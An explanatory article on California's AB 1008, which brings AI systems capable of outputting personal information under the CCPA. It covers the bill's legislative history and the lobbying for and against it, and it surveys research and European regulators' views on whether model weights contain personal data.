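# AB 1008: personal information in AI models under California's privacy law

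## What does AB 1008 say, and what does it add to the CCPA?

AB 1008 is a 2024 California law about personal information in artificial intelligence systems. It adds one paragraph to the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024.

The new paragraph is section 1798.140(v)(4) of the Civil Code. It opens with the statement that personal information "can exist in various formats", and three lists of examples follow. In the text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *AB-1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), the lists are:

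- physical formats, such as paper documents, printed images, vinyl records and video tapes;
- digital formats, such as text, image, audio and video files;
- abstract digital formats, such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

Under AB 1008, a Californian's home address is still personal information when a company holds it in a chatbot instead of a spreadsheet. The bill amends the CCPA's definition of "personal information" and creates no right or duty of its own. Because the CCPA's rights attach to personal information, they apply to anything the definition covers.

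Whether the paragraph changed the law is debatable. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024), the deputy policy director of the state's privacy agency, called the bill "a helpful reiteration of existing law" and recommended that the agency support it. The older definition was already broad and was not limited to any medium. On that view, businesses owed the same duties for their AI systems before AB 1008, and the new list only removes an argument against those duties. A company could respond that legislators usually amend a statute to change it.

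### The Act behind the clause

The Legislature enacted the CCPA in 2018, and voters rewrote much of it in 2020 through Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act. Under Proposition 24, legislators can amend the Act by majority vote, but only to further its purposes, so AB 1008 ends by declaring that it furthers those purposes.

The Act applies to for-profit companies that do business in California, decide why and how to process consumers' personal information, and meet any one of three thresholds:

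- gross revenue above $25 million in the previous calendar year, a figure that rises with inflation and that the accounting firm behind BDO's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* gives as $26.6 million for 2026;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year;
- earning at least half of annual revenue from selling or sharing such information.

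The big AI developers easily exceed the Act's revenue threshold. A start-up below the threshold that trains a model but doesn't trade in personal data may have no obligations under the Act, regardless of what its model can output. The Act doesn't cover nonprofits either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 923 (Becker)* (2026), gives OpenAI as an example of an uncovered nonprofit, but this is doubtful because OpenAI sells ChatGPT through a for-profit company.

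Personal information is anything that identifies or relates to a particular consumer or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one. A "consumer" is any California resident. The statute's examples include names, postal and email addresses, browsing history, location, employment details, fingerprints and faceprints. They also include inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or abilities. This matters for AI because a guess about a person can be personal information even if nobody recorded it in a database.

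Under the CCPA, consumers can ask a business what personal information it has collected about them and get a copy of that information. They can have the business delete the information or correct errors in it, and they can stop the business from selling it or sharing it to target ads at them across different companies' sites. They can also limit how the business uses sensitive information, such as health data or immigration status.

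A model's training data often describe people who never dealt with the developer, so it matters whether each of these rights covers data from third parties. Access, correction and opt-out requests cover such data, according to CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026), but the right to delete has covered only what a business collected from the consumer. SB 923, which became law in September 2026, extends that right to information collected "from or about the consumer" (quoted in CalMatters, 2026). The change takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026).

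The state's Attorney General and the California Privacy Protection Agency, which now goes by CalPrivacy, both enforce the Act. CalPrivacy also writes regulations under it. The Governor appoints the chair and one other member of the agency's five-member board, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one member each.

### What stays exempt

Some information about people is not "personal information" under the Act, and AB 1008 leaves all of these exemptions standing. The widest is for publicly available information, which comes in three kinds:

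- information lawfully available from government records;
- information that a business reasonably believes the consumer, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public;
- information that someone else made available after the consumer disclosed it to them, if the consumer had not restricted it to a specific audience.

Biometric information that a business collects without the consumer's knowledge never counts as public. A separate exemption covers truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern.

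In the 2018 Act, the exemption covered only government records, and only for uses compatible with the purpose for which the government kept them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435 (Wahab)* (2026). The Legislature dropped the compatibility condition in 2019, and Proposition 24 added the other two kinds of exempt information in 2020.

Deidentified information is also exempt. It must be information that nobody could reasonably link to a particular consumer or use to infer things about one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly commit not to reidentify anyone, and bind recipients by contract to the same rules. Removing names from a training set is therefore not enough by itself. Aggregate information, such as average spending by postcode, also falls outside the definition because it describes groups without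 identifying individuals.

AB 1008 changed only the layout of the paragraph on public information. A companion bill, the California Legislature's *SB-1223 Consumer privacy* (2024), prints the section both with and without AB 1008's changes. Both versions include the same three kinds of public information, one in a running sentence and the other in a numbered list. Two researchers at the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, credit AB 1008 with clarifying that covertly collected biometric data are not public, but that rule dates from 2018 and also appears in the version without AB 1008's changes.

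So information that was exempt in a paper record stays exempt in a model. The new paragraph describes the formats in which "personal information" can exist, and the two paragraphs before it already exclude public, deidentified and aggregate information from that term. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on a county's property records, and the chatbot outputs a homeowner's name and address. The CCPA gives the homeowner no claim over that address because it comes from government records. Suppose the chatbot also outputs the address of a tenant, which is in no public record and came from a shop's customer file that the developer bought. The two outputs may look the same, but the tenant's address was personal information in the file and remains so in the chatbot.

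It is less clear how much scraped web text falls outside the Act. In its analysis of SB 923, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asserts that the third kind of public information lets businesses keep any data they scrape from the internet. The statutory wording is narrower, and a stolen patient file that a hacker posts online, for example, does not clearly fit any of the three kinds. Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, more cautiously describes a loophole that could "potentially" leave a significant amount of personal information outside the Act. The broad exemption remains law because SB 435, a bill to narrow it, stalled on 13 August 2026 when a committee held it back (LegiScan, *CA SB435*, 2026).

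### Models, weights and systems

A model is a program that a developer makes by training instead of by writing out rules. For a chatbot, training means running a huge body of text through the program and adjusting its weights (internal numbers, often billions of them) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. After training, the model runs on the weights without needing the text, and nobody can look up a name in the weights as they would in a spreadsheet. An AI system is the model together with its interface, the filters that block some answers, and often a search tool.

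Suppose a user asks a chatbot where Jane Doe of Fresno lives, and it gives a street address. The address may be correct because it appeared in the training text and the model can reproduce it. A search tool may instead have fetched it from a web page, in which case the model's weights contributed little. Or the model may have produced a plausible address where Doe has never lived. If the developer has added a filter for home addresses, the user may see only a refusal, even though the underlying model is the same.

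In 2024, the agency's staff worried about a case similar to the first. Mahoney cited researchers at Indiana University who gave ChatGPT names and email addresses of New York Times reporters through its programming interface and found that later queries could return such names and addresses.

### The text now in force

SB 1223, which was before the Legislature at the same time as AB 1008, also amended section 1798.140. It added neural data, meaning measurements of a person's nervous system, to the list of sensitive information. When two bills amend the same section, the later one can erase the earlier one's changes. The drafters therefore gave each bill an alternative version of the section that combined both sets of changes and would take effect only if that bill became law second.

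Newsom signed AB 1008 and SB 1223 on the same day, but SB 1223 came second in the chapter order. AB 1008 is chapter 802 of the Statutes of 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1008* (2024), and SB 1223 is chapter 887. SB 1223's combined text is therefore the version that took effect on 1 January 2025, and it includes AB 1008's paragraph unchanged. The Legislature re-enacted the section in July 2025 in a housekeeping bill, AB 1170, again with the paragraph word for word, according to the copy in AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025). The June 2026 draft of SB 435 reprints the paragraph without proposing any change.

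### Reading the words

The phrase "can exist" can be read as saying only that AI systems may hold personal information, just as paper may, though a blank sheet holds none. A consumer or regulator would then still have to show that a given system holds information about a given person. On a stronger reading, the condition attached to AI systems, the only item in the three lists that has one, may be meant to supply that proof. If a system is capable of outputting Doe's address, then for legal purposes Doe's address exists in it. Even on that reading, the capacity to output one person's address would not prove that the system holds anyone else's.

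AB 1008 uses the word "systems" but doesn't define it. Another law of the same session, AB 2885, defines artificial intelligence for parts of California law, broadly enough to cover almost any machine that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The IAPP researchers welcome that definition as a common understanding of the term, but AB 1008 doesn't refer to it. The paragraph of AB 1008 that uses the word "systems" also doesn't mention models or weights, though an earlier version of the bill named model weights.

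A company could argue from this that the test applies to the whole product, filters included, so a chatbot that reliably blocks home addresses is not capable of outputting them. The opposing argument is that a system includes its model, so information in the model is also in the system. Search tools complicate both arguments, because a system that uses one can output an address that its weights never held. Because the lists are open ("including, but not limited to"), a file of weights that no one has built into a product might still count as another abstract digital format. That would depend on whether weights hold personal information at all, which is both a technical and a legal dispute.

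The condition "capable of outputting" does not specify who is seeking the information or how hard they try. It could mean what an ordinary user gets from an ordinary question, what a determined attacker extracts after thousands of attempts, or what an engineer with direct access to the weights can get with the filters off. The Indiana researchers fall somewhere in between, because they used a channel open to customers but had to feed the system material first.

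AB 1008 refers to AI systems "capable of outputting personal information", without the word "reasonably" before "capable". The same section does use "reasonably" elsewhere. Information is personal if someone could reasonably link it to a consumer, and deidentified if no one reasonably could. The omission could mean that any capability counts, however remote. Another reading is that the output must itself be personal information, so the reasonableness test in that definition still applies.

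Read literally, the condition covers almost any chatbot, even one whose training data contained no personal information, because almost any chatbot can repeat an address that the user has just typed. A court could avoid this result by requiring that the information come from within the system, but invented information would still be a problem. The CCPA gives consumers a right to correct inaccurate personal information, so a false statement about a real person can fall under the Act. The court would then have to decide whether a made-up address "exists" in the system before anyone asks for it.

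## How did the bill change, and who supported and opposed it?

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1008 in February 2023 to tighten permits for keeping wild animals. Two months later she turned it into a bill to protect the western Joshua tree, a desert plant, and the Assembly passed that version in May 2023. She then cancelled its first Senate hearing, and the bill sat untouched until 10 June 2024, when she replaced the whole text with amendments to the CCPA, a practice Californians call "gut and amend".

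The legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 1008* (2024), a bill-tracking page, gives these versions and votes:

| Date of text | What the bill would do | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2023 | Tighten permits for keeping wild animals | None |
| 13 April 2023 | Protect the western Joshua tree | Assembly 61–15 (31 May 2023), after two committee votes |
| 10 June 2024 | List model weights as a format for personal information; end the public-information exemption for scraped web data | None before further changes |
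| 3 July 2024 | List AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" instead of weights; leave the exemption alone | Senate Judiciary Committee 9–2 (2 July 2024), on condition of these changes |
| 23 August 2024 | Same as July, plus alternative text to fit with SB 1223 | Senate 29–9 (30 August 2024); Assembly 55–15 (31 August 2024) |

The 61–15 Assembly vote that Senate staff still listed in their August 2024 summaries was on an earlier version of the bill, which concerned trees. The Assembly voted on the AI text only once, on the last day of the session. The Senate Judiciary Committee held the only hearing on that text, and no Assembly committee examined it, not even the privacy committee that Bauer-Kahan chaired. Newsom signed the bill on 28 September, two days before the deadline given by the privacy-law blog Byte Back (2024).

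### The June text

In June, the bill's list of abstract digital formats ended with "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The bill also provided that information was not "publicly available" if someone gathered it "from internet websites using automated mass data extraction techniques" (scraping).

The scraping clause would probably have had the larger effect, because developers train chatbots largely on scraped web pages. Under the June text, the exemption for public information would no longer have covered anything they had scraped, even government records. A homeowner's address scraped from a county website could have become personal information, though it would have stayed exempt if a clerk had copied it by hand. The separate exemption for truthful, lawfully obtained information on matters of public concern would have remained.

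Bauer-Kahan gave her reasons for the bill in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), the staff analysis for the July hearing. She argued that hackers post stolen personal records online, developers scrape the internet for training text, and the trained models can repeat some of that text. A chatbot can therefore give strangers a person's details without that person's knowledge or consent. Her examples included the 2017 Equifax breach, which exposed the data of 147 million people, and a January 2024 leak of more than 26 billion records.

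The analysis gives no example of a chatbot repeating a record from any of these breaches. The breaches were also weak support for the scraping clause, because stolen records arguably never met the exemption's conditions. The clause would have mattered more for official records and ordinary web text, such as staff directories and old forum posts.

Her argument for the format clause, which did not depend on breaches, was that if a model can recite its training data, personal information in that data is still personal information after training. She compared language models to compressed files and warned that a company could sell people's data by selling a model that contains it. Assembly staff added in August that, without the clause, such a company might avoid registering as a data broker. Neither she nor the staff named a company that had done this.

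### Why both clauses went

Sixteen organisations opposed the June text, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and nobody had registered support in time for the hearing. The opponents included technology groups such as TechNet, as well as insurers, advertisers, estate agents, land title companies and the Coalition for Sensible Public Records Access.

In a joint letter, they objected that public information "does not suddenly become nonpublic by virtue of how a person accesses" it. They argued that the scraping clause would violate First Amendment rights to receive and share information, disrupt industries that rely on public records, and possibly interfere with research and public safety.

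The objection is strong in the county website example, because the homeowner's privacy is much the same however the address was copied. But the method of collection already matters under the CCPA's rule on covertly collected biometric data. A supporter of the clause could also argue that scraping lets a company assemble millions of scattered details that no clerk would gather by hand. Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the clause before the committee voted, so no court has had to consider the First Amendment argument against it.

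The coalition also objected that model weights hold no personal data, so a developer could not find or delete anyone's information in them. Bauer-Kahan responded by replacing "model weights" with the present wording about AI systems. Committee staff described this as a clarification "in response to confusion from opposition", which suggests she did not regard it as a retreat. Weights remained in dispute because an AI system includes its model, and opponents continued to argue that the new wording could cover them.

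After the amendments, the Professional Background Screening Association joined the list of opponents, bringing it to seventeen names by August. But such lists can be out of date, and Mahoney cautioned in July that the positions on file concerned the June text and might not apply to the new one. The September request for a veto is better evidence of who still opposed the bill. Only seven of the seventeen signed it, along with the Bay Area Council. The real estate agents, land title companies, background screeners and public-records coalition did not. Their main worry may well have been the scraping clause, although a missing signature does not prove that a group had changed its mind.

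### Two related bills

Bauer-Kahan wrote two other bills in 2024 about personal data in AI training. Both would have created new duties, and both failed.

AB 2877 would have barred developers covered by the CCPA from training AI on the personal information of anyone under 16 without permission. Children aged 13 to 15 could have given permission themselves, while younger children would have needed a parent to give it. Even with permission, the developer would have had to deidentify and aggregate the data before training. By late June the bill also covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and allowed exceptions under certain conditions, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2877* (2024). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored the bill.

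AB 3204 would have created a public register of "data digesters". The term covered any organisation, including nonprofits, that built or substantially modified an AI system by training it on the personal data of at least 1,000 people or households. Each data digester would have had to register with CalPrivacy every year, pay a fee and list the categories of personal data it had used. Fines for not registering would have started at $200 a day and risen to $5,000 a day after a public notice.

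Trade associations said that AB 3204's register would cover hundreds of thousands of businesses and expose trade secrets. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *Data Digesters Registration Act* (2024) that amendments had since narrowed the bill mainly to developers, and that the form would have about twenty yes-or-no boxes for the whole company. AB 3204 died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee and AB 2877 in the Senate Appropriations Committee, according to the privacy committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary*.

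The case for these bills is in tension with AB 1008. Bauer-Kahan said in support of AB 3204 that AI systems "cannot be 'untrained'" and that training data "will forever be a part of that product". The staff analysis of AB 2877, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), likewise said that a developer could remove data only by retraining the model from scratch. Staff therefore advised legislators who wanted a "right to be forgotten" by AI to regulate training data before it went into a model.

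Two months later, Bauer-Kahan proposed listing model weights as a format for personal information, which would extend the CCPA's right to delete to them. The industry coalition objected that developers could not carry out such deletions. She and her opponents had nearly agreed that deletion was difficult in practice, but she thought the data stayed in the model permanently, while they thought it had never been there. In August, Assembly staff wrote that a company could comply by preventing the model from outputting the information.

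### CalPrivacy and the privacy groups

Legislative staff list CalPrivacy as the only supporter of the AI version of the bill. Mahoney recommended support in a memo of 11 July, nine days after the hearing, and the agency was on the list by early August.

She thought companies already had a duty of data minimisation for personal information in AI systems, in addition to answering consumers' requests. This duty means collecting and using no more information than they need for a stated purpose. She added that the agency was already drafting regulations on AI training. Under the March 2024 draft, consumers could in some situations refuse to let companies use their information to train automated decision-making technology, and companies that trained large language models on personal information had to submit risk assessments.

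Before AB 1008 passed, companies could learn from the staff memo how their regulator's staff read the existing law, though such a memo does not bind a court.

No privacy group appears on either side in the staff analyses of the AI text. CalMatters' page lists the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council as supporters, but their positions date from April 2023 and concern the Joshua tree. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Oakland Privacy and Secure Justice all backed the register in another Bauer-Kahan bill, AB 3204, which the Foundation called "a good first step", but that is not evidence that they supported AB 1008. The rewrite came about three weeks before the hearing, which may explain why no privacy group had written by July, but not why none was listed in late August.

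### The request for a veto

On 6 September 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce and seven other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. Their letter, *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), makes two main claims. The first is that the bill was unnecessary because there had been "zero dispute" that the CCPA protects personal information in any format, whether a business keeps it in a shoebox, a database or the cloud. The second is that the bill was wrong because model weights are "just numbers" and contain no personal information.

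The claim that nobody disputed the point is true for shoeboxes and databases, but the Chamber disputed it for AI systems in the same letter. The Chamber and CalPrivacy's staff both thought the older law was clear, yet they read it in opposite ways. If a consumer had asked a chatbot developer in 2023 for all the personal information it had collected about her, the developer would have searched only its files and chat logs under the Chamber's reading, while the model could have counted too under CalPrivacy's. A legislator who wanted to settle that disagreement had a reason to amend the Act.

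The Chamber could reply that its two claims are consistent because format is irrelevant wherever personal information exists, but none exists in model weights. On this view, AB 1008 adds a mistake to a law that was fine without it. This position is coherent, but it depends entirely on the technical claim that weights hold no personal information. If a model does hold some, the Chamber's own principle about format would bring the model under the CCPA even without AB 1008.

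The California Chamber of Commerce had a stronger argument when it complained that the bill did not define "AI systems". Bauer-Kahan already had a definition of artificial intelligence, which she was carrying AB 2885 to standardise and had put into AB 2877. The Chamber also said that she had "inexplicably" rejected its proposed amendment, but it did not describe the amendment to Newsom.

Two of its other arguments are weaker. It warned that a list of formats could leave businesses unsure whether the CCPA applies only in certain contexts, but the words "including, but not limited to" largely answer that. It also suggested that AB 2013, another bill from the same session, addressed concerns about training more directly. AB 2013, which Newsom also signed, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. That may help a Californian guess whether a model was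 trained on her data, but it does not give her a way to have anything corrected or deleted.

### A letter that took no side

The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a nonprofit that works on privacy policy, wrote to Newsom on 11 September without asking him to sign or veto the bill. It said regulators would probably need to issue guidance if the bill became law, because the text does not make clear whether it concerns single models or the larger systems built around them. The text also does not make clear whether it covers every kind of AI model or only some, such as large language models and models designed to handle personal data. The Forum thought the July wording might still apply to weights inside an AI system.

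The Forum warned that if models contain personal information, businesses may have to apply individual rights such as deletion to the models themselves, which could discourage companies from developing models in California.

The Future of Privacy Forum also urged CalPrivacy and the Attorney General to consult regulators elsewhere before taking a position, even if they ended up disagreeing with them. CalPrivacy had signed a cooperation agreement in June 2024 with the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which was studying how the GDPR applies to AI models. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July that large language models store no personal data, but it offered its paper as a basis for debate, and European regulators had not yet agreed on a common position. The Forum neither endorsed nor rejected Hamburg's view.

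## Do a model's weights contain personal information?

In Sacramento, Bauer-Kahan compared language models to .zip files, while industry groups said that weights are "just numbers" and contain no personal information. They also argued over a paper, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) by Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues. Research since then does not fully support either claim. A model's weights can contain one person's phone number but nothing about her neighbour, so the question has no single answer for a whole model.

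### What the compression paper showed

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Any program that does this can also compress text, because likely text takes fewer bits (ones and zeros) to record. Text with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so text with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and text with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A sender can transmit only those bits, and a recipient can recover the text by running the same model.

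Delétang and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. It shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, while gzip, a common compression program, shrank it to 32.3%. Chinchilla also beat PNG on images and FLAC on recorded speech, despite being trained on text.

The image and speech results support the industry's objection to Bauer-Kahan's argument. If a model can compress recordings that it almost certainly never saw in training, compressing something well doesn't prove that the model has stored it. The researchers didn't measure how much of Chinchilla's training text anyone could recover from its weights. In this test, counting the weights as part of the compressed file would make it about 140 times as large as the original.

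Bauer-Kahan's own example has a similar problem. She imagined a business that uses a language model to compress personal information and sends the result to a buyer, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The customers' details are in the compressed file, and the model that decodes it need not have been trained on them. AB 1008 lists compressed files separately, so the buyer's file would be covered whether or not the model was.

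The industry's reply is no more conclusive. The California Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that the paper shows language models to be "prediction engines", but prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. A model can't reliably predict a random phone number unless it has somehow received information about that number. Describing a model's weights as "just numbers" doesn't settle the question either, because every digital file is made of numbers, including a customer spreadsheet.

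Bauer-Kahan's comparison also has some basis in how training works. The better a model predicts text, the shorter that text can be compressed, so a model that learns to predict its training text also learns to compress it. Researchers would have to measure how much of any one person's data stays in the weights.

### A worked example

Suppose Jane Doe has a random ten-digit phone number. There are ten billion possibilities, so specifying hers takes log₂(10,000,000,000), or 33.2 bits. If a model given only her name assigns a probability of 1/2 to the correct number, specifying it takes only one more bit. The other 32.2 bits came from the weights, because random digits can't be inferred from her name.

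A model that only guesses plausible phone numbers does far worse than one that has memorized the number. Knowing that American area codes and the three digits after them never start with 0 or 1 saves about 0.6 bits. If the prompt mentions Fresno, a model that has learned the local area code can save about ten bits, but this is information about Fresno and would help equally with anyone who lives there.

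If a model assigns a probability of 1/2 to Doe's number but produces only a plausible guess at her neighbour's, its weights contain Doe's number but not the neighbour's. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) proposes a similar definition, in which personal data in a model is any link between a person, a property and a value that someone can recover by querying the model. Under this definition, the model contains Doe's number even though nobody can point to the weights that hold it.

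A correct output doesn't always mean that the information is in the model's weights. If the user has already typed Doe's number, the model can repeat it from the prompt. A model can also work out an answer from general rules. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly states 2 to the power of 100, which it might have memorised or calculated. The paper therefore compares each model with a reference model that has learned the general patterns, and counts as memorised only the extra bits that the tested model saves when encoding the data.

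### How much fits in the weights

Morris and colleagues measured how much language models can memorise by training small ones on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn and so can only be memorised. The models stored more as the researchers added data, up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight.

Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight, based on synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight in a different set-up.

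Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. That is too little to hold a full copy of the text, so the .zip comparison fails for the training set as a whole.

But a random phone number takes only 33.2 bits, so the same capacity could in principle hold about 870 million of them, or about 190 million at the lowest estimate. A real model uses most of its capacity for other things, but lack of space is no reason to think that Doe's number is missing.

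When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random sequences, memorisation of individual passages fell as the training set grew. With enough data, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. This is good evidence that a large model retains little about the average passage. However, the researchers had removed duplicates, whereas a person's details can appear on hundreds of web pages. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that memorisation rises significantly with the number of times an example is repeated, as well as the size of the model and the length of the prompt.

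### Measurements of personal details

The Indiana University test that CalPrivacy's staff cited in 2024 is weak evidence about what a model retains from training, because the researchers had supplied the New York Times email addresses themselves. Work email addresses also tend to follow an employer's standard format, so a model may be able to infer others from a few examples.

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes older, more direct evidence. In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of verbatim passages of its training text, some of which included names and contact details.

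Later researchers measured how often models reproduce personal information from their training data. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, hand-checked 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from a public training set. They then gave models trained on that set the text before each detail. The largest model, Pythia-6.9B, reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest, with about a fortieth as many weights, reproduced 2.7%. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) reports similar rates for GPT-J, another open model.

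Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, dispute what such results mean. They tested models in 32 languages and found much lower rates to begin with:

| Study | Largest model tested | Email addresses reproduced | Phone numbers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Private Memorization Editing* | GPT-J | 16% | 4.0% |
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | 19.6% | 3.3% (4.9% for numbers with a country code) |
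| Luo and colleagues | mGPT-13B | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The researchers then examined the prompts that had succeeded. When the model produced the right email address, on average about 90% of the address overlapped with text already in the prompt, such as the person's name or employer. For many of the correct phone numbers, the prompt contained a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. Among prompts with little overlap, the success rate was nearly zero in every language.

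In terms of Doe's 33.2 bits, most of the information in those cases came from the prompt. This seriously challenges any study that counts correct outputs without checking what the prompt revealed, and Subramani and colleagues report no such check. But clues in the prompt don't explain everything they found. Pythia-6.9B reproduced 14.2% of the IP addresses, which nobody can guess from a person's name, although some may have appeared earlier in the same text. The gap between 20% and 1% for email addresses also exists before any correction for clues, so the models and training data must account for much of it.

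A near-zero average result on tests for retained training data doesn't show that a model contains no personal information. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, describe a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. On 1,000 training records, it would be expected to produce one false flag even if the model had retained nothing, so a few real cases wouldn't stand out. Such tests get their statistical power from pooling many records, and they are much less informative about any one person.

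These models are all small and old by the standards of late 2026. Researchers use them because their training data are public, and most developers of modern models don't disclose theirs. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) covers a somewhat newer model, Meta's Llama 3.2, and identifies birthdays, email addresses and home addresses as especially likely to leak. Today's leading models are much larger, which should increase memorisation, but developers can reduce it by removing duplicates and personal details before training. A current chatbot's rates could therefore be higher or lower than those in the table.

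There is little doubt that a model's weights contain personal information about famous people. Chatbots can give Tom Cruise's birthday without a search, as Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum. The dispute is over how famous a person must be for the weights to contain information about them.

### What European regulators think

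European regulators considered the question before California's did, because the GDPR gives people rights over their "personal data" much as the CCPA does over personal information. At first, they were fairly confident that a model's weights don't contain personal data.

Denmark's data protection authority assumed in 2023 guidance that a model is the result of processing personal data, not personal data itself. It compared models to statistical reports, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025). The authority accepted that attackers could sometimes identify people from a model's training data, and said this would be a data breach. But it is hard to see how extracting someone's details from a model could be a breach if the model never held them.

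Hamburg's regulator gave a fuller argument in July 2024. It said that training turns text into "abstract mathematical representations", which lack the targeted link to an individual that EU case law requires. Its theses, reprinted in *Adaptive Chunking* (2026), a paper on document search, conclude that people's data rights can't apply to the model itself. The rights still apply to the wider AI system when it processes personal data, and developers must still follow the law when they train on such data.

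Hamburg also argued that nobody can fully reconstruct the training set from a model. The capacity figures support this, but as the Future of Privacy Forum told Newsom, a model can still reproduce some personal information from its training set. The argument about missing links is also weak where a model reliably gives Doe's number after Doe's name and a different number after someone else's, because that is a link to an individual, even if it is spread over millions of weights.

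David Rosenthal, a technology lawyer, replied to Hamburg within days that the answer depends on who is using the model. According to Francis and colleagues, his view is that a model contains personal data for people who can reasonably be expected to prompt it for information about someone, and who have the means and the interest to identify that person. It doesn't contain personal data for a user who only asks it to fix spreadsheet formulas.

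In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on common positions, said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Its Opinion 28/2024 calls for a case-by-case assessment, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*. A model counts as anonymous only if there is at most an insignificant risk that someone could extract any individual's training data by querying the model or attacking it directly. Brännvall and colleagues note that, under the opinion, passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

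This standard is demanding because one person's details can be enough to fail it. Pythia-6.9B reproduced about 66 of the 483 details in the test. Even if clues in the prompt explain most of those, a few that the clues don't explain would make it hard to call the model anonymous.

Nolte and colleagues go further and argue that many language models are personal data. They point out that the format is irrelevant, since a JPEG or MP3 file can be personal data although nobody can read a face or a voice in its code. If someone can extract personal data from a model by reasonable means, then storing, sharing or uploading the model is processing under the GDPR. They suspect that regulators who disagree are worried that the consequences would be impractical. Those consequences are a real problem, but they don't affect whether the model contains personal data.

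EU law has since moved closer to Rosenthal's view on one point. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, according to *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026). The case was about pseudonymised data (in which codes replace names), not AI models.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft published for consultation in July 2026, adopt this relative approach and extend it to AI models. The draft keeps the rule that the risk must be insignificant for every individual. It also suggests comparing versions of the data produced with and without a person's records, to see whether an inference about her depends on them. Morris and colleagues use a reference model for much the same purpose. Brännvall and colleagues complain that the draft doesn't explain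 how to design such a test or how far to trust the result.

Copyright courts disagree about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In July 2026 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights organisation, against the AI music company Suno over six well-known songs (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*). The court held that the model contained copies because the originals could be extracted from it, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. The Freelance, a journalists' union publication that openly sides with rights holders, reported in *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) that this directly contradicts the London ruling in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Neither ruling decides a privacy case, but the Munich court's reasoning would count against Hamburg's view that training leaves only abstractions.

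### What carries over to California

The Future of Privacy Forum considers the GDPR's definition of personal data substantively similar to the CCPA's definition of personal information, so the European arguments are relevant in California. But Hamburg's main argument, that training turns text into something abstract, is unlikely to persuade a court applying a statute that lists "abstract digital formats". The statute's test is what a system is capable of outputting, and Hamburg never denied that chatbots can output personal data.

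The same wording can also help developers. Francis and colleagues think its emphasis on output suggests that the law does not necessarily treat models themselves as containing personal information. If it does, a company that buys or licenses a model could take on the same obligations as one that buys a large database of personal information.

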